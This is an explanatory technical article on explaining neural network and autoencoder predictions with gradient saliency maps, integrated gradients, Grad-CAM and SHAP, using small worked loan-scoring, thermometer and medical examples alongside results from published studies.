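# Explaining Neural Network and Autoencoder Predictions with Saliency Maps and SHAP

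## What an attribution is and which question it answers

A feature attribution gives each input of a trained model a number for how much that input mattered to one prediction. In a credit model, the inputs are items such as income and savings, and an analyst usually draws the attribution as a bar chart. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixels, and the attribution is drawn as a coloured picture. The usual methods are post-hoc, meaning the analyst applies them after training without changing the model. They exist because the models that predict best often contain thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can work out the reason for a prediction by reading them.

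Usage of these methods has been counted only in particular fields, but it is high there. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (November 2024) surveyed 118 firms. Of those already using AI, 81% used some explanation method and 64% used SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs by a rule from game theory. Scientists also use SHAP. A literature search in *Rule of Thumb* (2026) found 56 papers that used explanation methods to form new scientific hypotheses, and 39 of them used SHAP. Usage differs for images. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a review of 61 studies, SHAP accounts for only 6 of the 76 uses of a method. Grad-CAM, which draws a heat map from gradients inside the network, accounts for 36.

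### Networks, gradients and autoencoders

A trained neural network is a function that takes one number per feature and returns a score, such as the probability that an applicant will repay a loan. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum s, very often max(0, s), which turns a negative sum into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit known examples, and the weights stay fixed after that.

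A network small enough to check by hand has two inputs and one such unit:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − 2·x2)

Suppose a lender uses this two-input network to score loan applicants, with x1 for savings and x2 for income, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For such inputs, the score is savings plus twice the income, capped at 1. An applicant at (0, 0) scores 0, one at (0.2, 0.2) scores 0.6, and one at (1, 1) scores 1.

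The gradient lists how fast the score changes with each input when the others are held fixed. At (0.2, 0.2) it is (1, 2), so an extra 0.01 of savings adds 0.01 to the score and an extra 0.01 of income adds 0.02. At (1, 1) it is (0, 0), because the total is so far past the cap that a slight change in either input leaves the score at 1. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, but a network's gradient generally varies from point to point. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) explains each classification by the gradient of the class probability at that input. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in the feature raises or lowers the probability, and its size shows how strongly.

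An autoencoder is a network with as many outputs as inputs, and its task is to reproduce what it receives. The middle layer is narrow, so plain copying is impossible: the network has to squeeze each row of data into fewer numbers and rebuild the row from them. Engineers train it on data that are mostly normal. It then rebuilds normal rows well and does badly on rows that break the usual pattern. Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, measure the failure by the reconstruction error, the squared difference between input and output, summed over all features:

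L(x, x′) = (x1 − x1′)² + … + (xn − xn′)²

Here x′ is the reconstructed row, and the total is the anomaly score. A detector ranks rows by this score, and people inspect the highest-scoring ones.

The smallest useful example is an autoencoder for three thermometers in one tank. Their readings, measured as departures from the usual temperature, normally agree and average 0 over time. The middle layer therefore needs only one number, the mean of the readings, which the autoencoder outputs three times. Readings of (2, 2, 2) come back unchanged, with an error of 0. Readings of (3, 0, 0) have a mean of 1 and come back as (1, 1, 1), so the squared errors are 4, 1 and 1, and their sum, the anomaly score, is 6. The detector responds only to disagreement among the sensors, so it raises no alarm when all three readings are far too high by the same amount. Like a loan score, the anomaly score is a function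 from inputs to one number, so methods designed for loan scores can also be applied to it.

### One prediction or the whole model

A local explanation covers one prediction, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all its inputs, for example by ranking features by their average importance. The distinction hardly matters for a linear model, since one list of coefficients describes every case. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, observe that complex models cannot be summarised so compactly, but that the relation between inputs and output is easier to describe around a single case. In the dental review, 49 of the 61 studies offered only local explanations.

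A global ranking can be misleading for an individual case, as an example from Baehrens and colleagues shows. They trained a model on 2,000 compounds to predict which ones cause mutations in DNA, describing each compound by counts of 142 molecular substructures, and computed gradients for 4,512 others. When they ranked the substructures by mean gradient, nine of the ten known toxic groups were near the top. One of these groups, the epoxides, had a positive gradient in almost every compound that was not a steroid, but a gradient just below zero in almost every steroid that contained one. Chemists had known since 1983 that epoxides do not have this toxic effect in steroids, an exception that was visible in the local gradients but not in the overall ranking. A chemist who relied on the ranking to modify a steroid would have removed the wrong part of the molecule.

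### Three readings of the same chart

A customer who receives a chart with a long bar beside "income" can read it in several ways. The bar might show how much the score would change if income changed slightly, or how much income contributes to the gap between this score and another, such as the average applicant's. It might also mark income as the entry that is wrong, or as the cause of the real-world outcome. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, likewise list several things people want from an explanation: why a decision came out as it did, how it could have changed, and which inputs had the most influence. A number beside a feature's name does not by itself show which of these is meant.

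The loan score shows how much the answers can differ. We compare the applicant at (1, 1), whose score is 1, with an applicant at (0, 0), whose score is 0. We also assume that a clerk mistyped the first applicant's savings, which are really 0.

The right answer depends on the question. If the question is what a slight change would do, neither input matters, because the gradient is (0, 0). If the question is how to share the difference between the two scores, each input gets half under a rule that treats inputs with equal effects equally, because either savings or income alone would raise the score from 0 to 1. If the question is which entry is faulty, the answer is savings, but no calculation on f could find that out, because the network receives only the typed number, not the bank statement. Correcting the mistake would not change the score.

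In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) argue for a new method using a small example of the same pattern. The logical expression "1 OR 1" is true, and it stays true if either value alone is hidden. Methods that vary one input at a time therefore give both values zero, which they call an incorrect explanation. This criticism is fair if the user wanted to know how the two values share responsibility for the result, but zero correctly describes the effect of changing one value alone. The older methods were wrong only in presenting that effect as a value's share of responsibility.

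Baehrens and colleagues encountered the same difficulty with gradients. At the centre of a cluster of data, where the probability of the class peaks, the gradient is zero even though one of the features separates the classes. They proposed using second derivatives there, which show which feature is relevant but not whether raising or lowering it matters. They acknowledged that this also fails where the probability is flat, as it is around the loan applicant at (1, 1).

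Questions about causes are harder still, because the answer lies partly outside the model. Suppose the lender's network gives weight to savings because people with savings tend to have steady jobs. An applicant who borrows from a relative and deposits the money raises x1, and perhaps the score, without becoming more likely to repay. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these associations are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state. Scientists still use the methods in the hope of finding causes. The literature search in *Rule of Thumb* was meant to show that they draw hypotheses about causes in the world from tools that measure a model's sensitivity to its inputs.

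Anomaly detection adds another way for the answers to differ. *A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection* (Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen, 2023) gives the example of credit-card fraud. The bank wants to catch fraudsters, but the detector flags payments that are unusually large or come from a new place, and the explanation method may attribute the alarm to the hour because the payment happened at midnight. The tank has a milder form of the same problem. A broken thermometer and a jet of hot water next to a working thermometer can both produce the row (3, 0, 0), and no method can tell them apart from those three numbers.

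### How the methods arose

Most of the technical work has focused on measuring the effect of small input changes and on dividing a difference in output among the inputs. Baehrens and colleagues (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, June 2010) used the gradient, which measures the effect of small changes, to explain classifiers in general. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), which cites them as a forerunner, applied the gradient to deep image networks and displayed its size at each pixel as an image called a saliency map. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (same journal, January 2010) divided a prediction among its inputs using the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for splitting a group's earnings among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that six existing methods share one additive form, proved that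 within this form only the Shapley value has a certain set of desirable properties, and named the result SHAP. In 2019, Antwarg and colleagues applied SHAP to autoencoders to find which inputs had pushed the worst-reconstructed features away from their true values.

### What to settle before computing anything

Explaining a prediction starts with choosing which output to explain. A classifier has one output for each class. In an example from Štrumbelj and Kononenko, a simple model gives a woman travelling third class on the *Titanic* a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for passengers in general. Her sex raises her chance of survival, while her class and, slightly, her being an adult lower it. If the chosen output were "did not survive", these contributions would have the opposite signs. The choice between raw scores and probabilities also matters, because a class can gain probability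 merely because the scores of other classes fall. For this reason, Simonyan and colleagues used raw scores when they generated images typical of a class. An autoencoder offers even more outputs to choose from. For the readings (3, 0, 0), one could explain the total anomaly score of 6, the first sensor's error of 4, or that sensor's reconstructed value of 1. Antwarg and colleagues explain reconstructed values.

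An attribution also depends on how the inputs are grouped into features. A single pixel means little, and a language model may represent one word by a long list of numbers. Lundberg and Lee (2016) let one feature stand for a whole group of inputs, such as the presence of a word. If the lender lists savings as two accounts of 0.5 each, SHAP with (0, 0, 0) as the reference gives a quarter of the point to each account and half to income. Income now has the largest attribution, although the two accounts together still get half, as savings did before.

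A gradient needs no reference, but dividing a difference in output among the inputs requires one or more reference inputs to compare with. Sarpong and Commey list the common ones: a row of zeros, the average of the data, rows drawn from the training set, or a purpose-made input such as a blurred copy of an image. The reference determines how large a difference there is to divide. For "1 OR 1", Štrumbelj and Kononenko compare with all four combinations of values, taken as equally likely. Three of the four are true, so the expected output is 3/4, which leaves 1/4 to divide and gives each value 1/8. If the reference is "0 OR 0" instead, the same rule divides a difference of 1 and gives each value 1/2. An applicant who asks why other people got the loan needs a comparison with successful applicants, not with a row of zeros.

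## Computing a saliency map from gradients

A saliency map requires fewer choices than most attributions because there is no reference to choose. Given a trained classifier, an image and a class, one gradient calculation gives a number for every pixel. Simonyan and colleagues used a convolutional network, the standard image model at the time. Each layer of a convolutional network slides small filters across the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position, in grids called feature maps. They trained theirs on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes.

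### From a linear score to a backward pass

They start with a model that needs no explanation method. Suppose the score of class c is a weighted sum of the pixel values,

S_c(I) = w·I + b

where I is the image written out as one long list of numbers. A pixel whose weight is large, positive or negative, matters a lot to this score. A deep network has no such fixed list of weights, but close to any particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it. The first-order Taylor expansion supplies that function:

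S_c(I) ≈ w·I + b, with w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

The gradient at the image therefore takes the place of the weights. For the loan score at (0.2, 0.2), the approximation is exact because the score there is x1 + 2·x2. Simonyan and colleagues also noted that the pixels with the largest derivatives need the smallest change to move the score. They expected these pixels to lie on the object, which is plausible for photographs but not mathematically guaranteed.

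Backpropagation computes the gradient by starting at the output and working back through the layers, multiplying by the derivative of each one. During training, it computes how the error depends on the weights. For a saliency map, the weights stay fixed and the calculation continues down to the pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and a single backward pass gives the derivatives for all of them.

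Each pixel now has three derivatives, for red, green and blue. Simonyan and colleagues drop the signs and keep the largest of the three:

M_ij = max over colours k of |w_ijk|

A pixel with derivatives 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 for its three colour channels gets the value 0.7, the largest of their absolute values. The map therefore doesn't show which colour mattered, or whether more of it would raise or lower the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that ImageNet maps look clearer without signs. They suggest this is because the same kind of object can have gradients of either sign, negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a white ball on a dark one. For handwritten digits that are always white on black, they recommend keeping the sign, because a positive gradient there is evidence for the class.

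Simonyan and colleagues' network classified each photograph from ten cropped and mirrored versions, so they computed a saliency map for each version and averaged the ten maps. The maps only line up if each crop and reflection is undone before averaging.

### Why the gradient starts before the softmax

A classifier's last step is usually the softmax, which turns the raw class scores into probabilities that add up to 1: P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_k). Simonyan and colleagues differentiate the raw score S_c, since a probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. The derivative of the probability shows how:

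∂P_c/∂x = P_c · (∂S_c/∂x − Σ P_k · ∂S_k/∂x)

The sum runs over all classes, so a pixel can be bright in a probability map for "dog" only because it lowers the score for "cat". The bracket also approaches 0 as P_c approaches 1, so the map fades for the network's most confident predictions.

Raw scores also have a drawback. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) point out in *Not Just a Black Box* that an input which raises all the class scores equally has a gradient in each raw score, even though it leaves every probability unchanged. To correct for this, they subtract the average weights over all classes from each class's final-layer weights. If the user wants to know why the answer was "dog" and not "cat", the gradient of the difference between the two raw scores is more suitable than the gradient of either score alone.

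### The generated image is a different thing

The same paper contains a second technique, which people easily confuse with the saliency map because it also uses the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. Here the gradient serves to create an image. Starting from an image of zeros, the program changes the pixels step by step to maximise

S_c(I) − λ·‖I‖²

where the second term keeps the pixel values small, and it finally adds the average training image. The outcome is a synthetic picture that combines several aspects of how the class looks to the network. No photograph enters the calculation, so the picture is a global explanation of the class, while a saliency map explains one prediction.

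### The localisation test

Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge (ILSVRC-2013), where an entry had to name the object and draw a box around it, with five guesses per image. They suspected that a map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so they used it as a starting point for GraphCut, a program that divides an image by colour. They estimated the object's colours from pixels above the 95% quantile of saliency and the background's colours from pixels below the 30% quantile. GraphCut then labelled every pixel as object or background, and they drew the box around the largest connected group of object pixels.

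This procedure had a top-5 error of 46.4%. The winning entry, which was trained on marked object positions, reached 29.9%. The researchers' own entry from the previous year, also trained on positions, had an error of 50.0% on the same dataset.

This is a good result for a network trained without bounding boxes, and it means that the brightest pixels fall on the object often enough to be useful. But the result also depends on GraphCut, whose contribution is unknown, and on the classifier, because a wrong label counts as an error however good the map is (the network's top-5 classification error was 17.7% on the validation images). The 2012 entry also used an older kind of classifier, so the maps don't account for all of the improvement.

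### Saturation

For the loan applicant at (1, 1), the gradient is (0, 0) even though the score has risen from 0 to 1, so the gradient fails to measure the inputs' contributions. This problem, called saturation, occurs because the sum inside the unit is 1 − 1 − 2 = −2 and max(0, s) is flat for negative s. The backward pass therefore multiplies by a slope of zero for both inputs.

Removing one input at a time also gives zeros, as it did for "1 OR 1". *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), the paper on the reference-based method DeepLIFT, makes both points with a very similar network.

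Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, checked whether saturation also occurs in a real classifier, the 22-layer ImageNet network GoogLeNet (Inception). They took thirty random images, scaled each one from black to full brightness, and followed the probability of the winning class. It levelled off for every image, and for most of them at a fifth of full brightness. The raw scores levelled off too, so the softmax is not the only cause. Some of this flatness is probably desirable, because a dim photograph shows the same shapes as a bright one and a good classifier should recognise both. But it means the gradient at the actual image is computed where the score has almost stopped changing.

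One of their photographs shows the consequence. The network recognised a "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. When they blacked out those areas, the probability rose to 0.9966. They concluded that gradients do not reflect the importance of pixels, but a narrower conclusion is safer. Gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, and the blackout was a large one, so the map may still have correctly shown how tiny changes would affect a score already near its maximum. Explaining what made the network recognise a camera requires a different method.

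### Gradient times input

In a linear model, a feature's weight times its value is what the feature adds to the score. The counterpart for a network is the gradient times the input, which Shrikumar and colleagues describe as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input dropped to zero. For the applicant at (0.2, 0.2) it gives (0.2, 0.4), which adds up to the score of 0.6. At (1, 1) it gives (0, 0) again because the gradient is still zero, so multiplying by the input doesn't solve the saturation problem.

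Multiplying the gradient by the input also causes problems in images. The product looks sharper than the plain gradient, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from edges in the photograph that are absent from the gradient. A pixel with the value 0 also gets a score of 0, whatever its gradient. If 0 stands for black, the map for a black ball on a white background will leave out the ball, even when the classifier correctly recognises it.

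### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps are speckled. Smilkov and colleagues examined a single pixel's derivatives along a short path from an image to a copy that looks identical to a person. The network classified every image on the path correctly, yet the derivatives swung sharply. They propose to average the gradient over noisy copies of the image:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ gradient at (x + noise)

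The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. "SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" reports that a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values works well for Inception, and that the maps hardly change beyond 50 noisy copies of the image.

The evidence for smoothing was visual. Smoothed maps looked consistently more coherent than plain gradients in a random sample of 200 images. The paper acknowledges that there was no ground truth to compare with, and that the speckles might accurately reflect what the network does. A smoothed map describes the network's average behaviour in a neighbourhood of the image, which is useful but can hide a real irregularity at the image itself.

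SmoothGrad does not fix saturation either. Suppose the noise added to the applicant at (1, 1) has a σ of 0.2, the upper end of the recommended range. The gradient is nonzero only if x1 + 2·x2 falls below 1, which happens in about four noisy copies in a million. With 50 copies, the result is almost certainly (0, 0).

Noise can also produce impossible inputs. At (0.2, 0.2), the same σ makes savings negative in about one in six copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes up to 12.6% of the noise that remains in smoothed image maps to such inputs.

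### Integrated gradients

To deal with saturation, an attribution has to take account of what happened before the score went flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, do so by adding up gradients along the straight line from a reference r to the input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − r_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + α(x − r))/∂x_i dα

The integral is the average derivative along the line, and the factor in front is the distance that the feature travels.

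For the loan applicant, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs through the points (α, α). The score there is 3α until α reaches 1/3, and 1 afterwards. The gradient is (1, 2) on the first third of the line and (0, 0) on the rest, so its average is (1/3, 2/3). Each feature changes by 1, so the attributions are 1/3 for savings and 2/3 for income, which add up to the score's full rise from 0 to 1.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over m points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues report that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise users to compare the sum of the attributions with the difference between the two outputs, and to add points if the two don't match. For the loan score with 20 points, only six lie before the cap, so the attributions are (0.3, 0.6) and their sum is 10% less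 than the difference. With 50 points, the attributions are (0.32, 0.64) and their sum is 4% less.

Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method with axioms, properties that an attribution ought to have, because they could not think of an experiment that separated a faulty attribution from a faulty model or from the side effects of altering the data. The sensitivity axiom requires that if the input and the reference differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient fails this even for the one-input network 1 − max(0, 1 − x) at x = 2 with a reference of 0. Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. Gradients have this property, while DeepLIFT and a related method, layer-wise relevance propagation, do not. Integrated gradients satisfy both axioms, as well as completeness,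 which means that the attributions add up to the output minus the reference output.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. If savings rise from 0 to 1 before income does, the score reaches its cap before income changes, so savings get credit for the whole point. If income rises first, it gets the credit. Both paths satisfy completeness, as do the many paths between them. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line because it treats interchangeable features alike, and they present a proof that no other single path does so in general. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it restores uniqueness with additional axioms.

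SHAP averages over both orders instead of following the straight line, which gives each feature half a point. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same conflict for min(x1, x2) at (1, 3). Integrated gradients attribute the whole output to x1, because it is always the smaller value along the line, while averaging over orders gives each input 1/2. They call a preference for either result somewhat subjective, and the loan example is consistent with that view.

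The method has helped find faults in models. In a network that predicts the activity of molecules, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms had identical attributions despite being bonded to different neighbours. They traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms and bonds. In a model that sorts questions by type of answer, the name "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question. Both findings concern what the model does, and a developer can confirm them without trusting the attribution.

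### Guided backpropagation

Another group of methods changes the backward pass. The first was DeconvNet, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to see which pattern in an image activates a given unit. DeconvNet runs the network in reverse from that unit to the pixels, undoing the pooling steps (which keep only the largest value in each small area), setting negative values to zero, and applying the filters backwards. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to computing a gradient, except at the units that apply max(0, s).

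In the true gradient, a ReLU passes back the signal from the layer above only if the unit's input was positive in the forward pass. The DeconvNet instead passes the signal back only if the signal itself is positive, whatever the unit's input was. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduces guided backpropagation, which requires both conditions.

| Unit's input in the forward pass | Signal from above | Gradient | DeconvNet | Guided backpropagation |
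|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| positive | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| negative | +2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| negative | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pictures are much crisper than plain gradients, but they no longer show how the score responds to the pixels. Springenberg and colleagues note that the rule does not compute a true gradient. In the two-input network, the score subtracts the only unit's output, so the backward signal reaching that unit is −1 for every applicant. Guided backpropagation sets this negative signal to zero, so it returns (0, 0) everywhere, even at (0.2, 0.2), where both inputs matter. Sundararajan and colleagues use a similar network to prove that both modified methods violate sensitivity.

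The running example now allows a direct comparison. The reference for integrated gradients is (0, 0), and SmoothGrad uses a σ of 0.2.

| Method | At (0.2, 0.2), score 0.6 | At (1, 1), score 1 | Usual number of backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Gradient times input | (0.2, 0.4) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, expected value | (0.81, 1.63) | almost (0, 0) | 50 |
| Integrated gradients | (0.2, 0.4) | (1/3, 2/3) | 20 to 300 |
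| Guided backpropagation | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 |

### Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation has a further weakness in photographs with several objects. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, show a picture of a cat and a dog for which the guided maps for the two classes are nearly identical. Their own method stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps respond to larger parts of objects and still preserve position. It averages the gradient of the raw class score over each feature map to get one weight per map, adds up the maps with these weights, and sets negative totals to zero:

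Grad-CAM = max(0, Σ α_k · A_k)

Here A_k is a feature map and α_k its average gradient.

Grad-CAM's heat map separates the cat from the dog, but it is coarse. For VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network, the map has 14 by 14 cells, which the software enlarges to the size of the photograph. On the ImageNet localisation task with VGG-16, Selvaraju and colleagues measured a top-5 error of 46.4% for Grad-CAM and 51.5% for the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues. Part of the gap may come from the different procedures the two methods used to draw their boxes. Grad-CAM works well for showing which side of a picture influenced the prediction, but it cannot show whether the network relied on a hairline crack in a bone or on the bone around it.

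### What a black reference hides

Integrated gradients require a reference image, usually a black one. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend that the reference score close to zero, so that the attributions divide up almost all of the output, and that it contain no signal of its own. A score near zero is not enough, because an attacker can imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero. If that photograph were the reference, traces of the alteration would appear in the map.

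A black reference meets both conditions for most photographs, but it hides black pixels. The formula multiplies by x_i − r_i, so a pixel that equals the reference gets an attribution of exactly zero. The black ball therefore disappears from the map, as it did with gradient times input. This matters more in medicine. Tooth decay looks dark on an X-ray, so a black reference shrinks the attribution of the pixels a dentist would look at. A white reference restores their attribution but hides the bright areas.

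The choice of reference can also change the proportions among features with nonzero attributions. If the lender compares the applicant at (1, 1) with someone at (0.5, 0), whose score is 0.5, the score reaches its cap a fifth of the way along the line between them. Savings then get 0.1 and income gets 0.4, a ratio of 1 to 4 instead of 1 to 2. Both ratios are correct, because each explains the applicant's score relative to a different reference.

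The effect of the reference can be hard to distinguish from a finding about the model. In photographs of the retina, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive attributions around the edges of lesions and negative ones inside, and inferred that their network for diabetic eye disease attends to the boundary. They had used a black reference, which they say may give cleaner pictures of edges. Repeating the calculation with a reference of random noise, which they consider equally free of objects, would be an easy way to check the inference.

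### Gradient maps on current architectures

Researchers developed all these methods on convolutional networks. Many current image models are vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers, and use attention in every layer to exchange information among patches. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 attribution methods to eight networks on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Its pointing test measures how often a map's brightest pixel lies inside a box around the object. Because the boxes are large, a random pixel lands inside one 61% of the time. A stricter measure is the share of the map's brightness that falls inside the object's exact outline, which is 18% for a random map.

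| Method | ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ViT-B/16 (plain transformer) | Swin-B (transformer with local windows) | EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 82% / 44% | 65% / 30% | 62% / 29% | 66% / 38% |
| Integrated gradients | 92% / not measured | 64% / not measured | 66% / not measured | 90% / not measured |
| SmoothGrad | 97% / 46% | 85% / 40% | 79% / 37% | 92% / 45% |
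| Grad-CAM | 98% / 58% | 93% / 56% | 100% / 51% | 55% / 27% |

*In each cell, the first figure is the pointing test and the second is the share of brightness on the object.*

On the plain transformer, the brightest pixel of a gradient map is hardly more likely to fall inside the box than a random one, and integrated gradients do no better. The whole map still carries some information about position, since 30% is well above 18%. Grad-CAM does very well except on linear attention, a form of attention that needs less compute, where it scores below chance in the pointing test. Method rankings correlate only weakly between networks, at 0.35 on average, so a method's results on ResNet-50 are poor evidence of how well it will work on other networks. *HiLRP* (2026) likewise reports that the pointing accuracy of gradient methods varies by as much as 30 points across ten architectures.

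These tests have the same limitation as the 2013 challenge, because a map scores well for finding the object, whereas the network may also use the surroundings. Nishankar and colleagues add that their networks differ in size as well as design. However, their stability measurements, which do not depend on where the object is, are consistent with the test results. On average, small changes to the photograph altered the gradient map about three and a half times as much on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50.

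Part of the trouble comes from the patches. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found a visible grid of 16-by-16-pixel squares in gradient-based maps from ViT-B/16, which it attributes to the backward signal reaching each patch's pixels separately. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) traces the instability to the layers. An attention layer computes a matrix from its input and then multiplies the input by that matrix. By the product rule, the layer's derivative has one part for the matrix and another for how the matrix changes with the input. The second part can fluctuate wildly, so DAVE discards it and averages the first over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image.

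On a ViT-B model, DAVE scored 60.2% in a pointing test, compared with 58.4% for the best earlier method, 39.9% for integrated gradients, 34.3% for SmoothGrad and 32.7% for gradient times input. This is a large improvement over the older gradient methods, but DAVE omits part of the derivative, so its map no longer measures how the score responds to a small change in the input. SmoothGrad beat gradient times input by less than two points in this study, compared with 21 points in the benchmark. The two used different pointing tests, and neither result establishes how much smoothing helps on a transformer.

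### Settings to record and signs of a bad map

Two analysts can produce quite different saliency maps for the same prediction, so each map should be reported with its settings. Sarpong and Commey propose a reporting checklist for this reason. For any gradient map, the record should include the network and its exact weights, the class explained, whether the gradient was computed from the value before or after the softmax, and how the software combined the three colour channels. For SmoothGrad, it should also include σ, the number of copies and the random seed. Integrated gradients require the reference, the number of points and the remaining gap in the sum.

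The reference needs care because many programs subtract the average colour from every pixel before the network receives the image. An array of zeros then represents a greyish average rather than black. The essential setting for Grad-CAM is the layer. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that a transformer has no single counterpart to the convolutional feature map, and that different adaptations use patch representations, attention matrices or other internal values.

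A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, which leaves the map almost entirely black on an ordinary colour scale. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile to prevent this. If the uncapped values are close to zero everywhere, saturation is the more likely cause of the black map, and rescaling the colours would only magnify the small gradients that remain.

Some faults are visible in a single saliency map. A regular grid with the same spacing as the patches comes from the architecture. If the map looks like a line drawing of the photograph, its detail may come from multiplying the gradient by the input or from guided backpropagation. Other faults are visible only when comparing maps. The map may look the same for a different class, its bright areas may move with a new random seed, or it may stay much the same when random weights replace the trained ones.

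The most direct check is to cover the bright region and run the network again. Zeiler and Fergus did this by moving a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball. The network still predicted "pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it predicted "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball in view. This check can also mislead, because the network may never have seen a grey square and a saturated score may not change when one region is covered. If the score doesn't change, as with the reflex camera, the analyst should at least compute integrated gradients before reporting which pixels produced the prediction.

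## How SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs

Integrated gradients move all the features from the reference to the input together, whereas SHAP switches them on one at a time. A feature's effect on the prediction can depend on which features are already on, so SHAP follows Lloyd Shapley's rule and averages each feature's effect over every possible order.

### Shapley's rule

The rule uses a value function v, which assigns a number to every coalition S, a subset of features treated as present while the rest are treated as missing. The value v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. With a single reference, the analyst computes v(S) by setting every feature outside S to its reference value and running the model. A feature's marginal contribution is the change in v when it is added to the features before it in an ordering, and its Shapley value is the average of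 this change over all orderings. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the Shapley value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random.

*The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, a commentary on Lundberg and Lee's work, shows the arithmetic with a medical example. An analyst estimates the probability that a health-care worker has COVID-19 from three facts: no cough, a fever and a positive swab.

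| Facts available | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| No cough | 0.05 |
| Fever | 0.20 |
| Swab | 0.96 |
| No cough, fever | 0.15 |
| No cough, swab | 0.93 |
| Fever, swab | 0.99 |
| All three | 0.98 |

Three facts can be added in six orders. The fever comes first in two of them and adds 0.10 each time. It adds 0.10 when it follows only the missing cough, 0.03 when it follows only the swab, and 0.05 in each of the two orders where it comes last. Its average over the six orders is 0.07. The same calculation gives −0.03 for the missing cough and 0.84 for the swab. The three values add up to 0.88, which is the rise in the prediction from 0.10 to 0.98.

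Grouping the orders by the features that come before feature i gives the usual formula:

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, d is the number of features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i, (d − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, and d! orders in total. When the swab is the only feature before the fever, this share is 1!·1!/3! = 1/6.

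Sarpong and Commey mention an alternative, the Banzhaf value, which weights all coalitions equally. In the medical example, the three Banzhaf values add up to 0.875 instead of 0.88, so 0.005 of the rise would go unexplained.

Lundberg and Lee illustrate the rule with two small games. In the first, a patient's sickness score is 5 with only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, whichever symptom is added first raises the score by 5 and the other then lowers it by 3, so each symptom gets (5 − 3)/2 = 1. In the second game, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group earns a dollar for each question its best member got right. The first man adds $5 in the three of the six possible orders where he comes before the second man, and $1 in the other three, so he gets the average, $3. The second man adds $4 when he comes before the first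 and nothing otherwise, so he gets $2. The third man never adds anything, so he gets $0.

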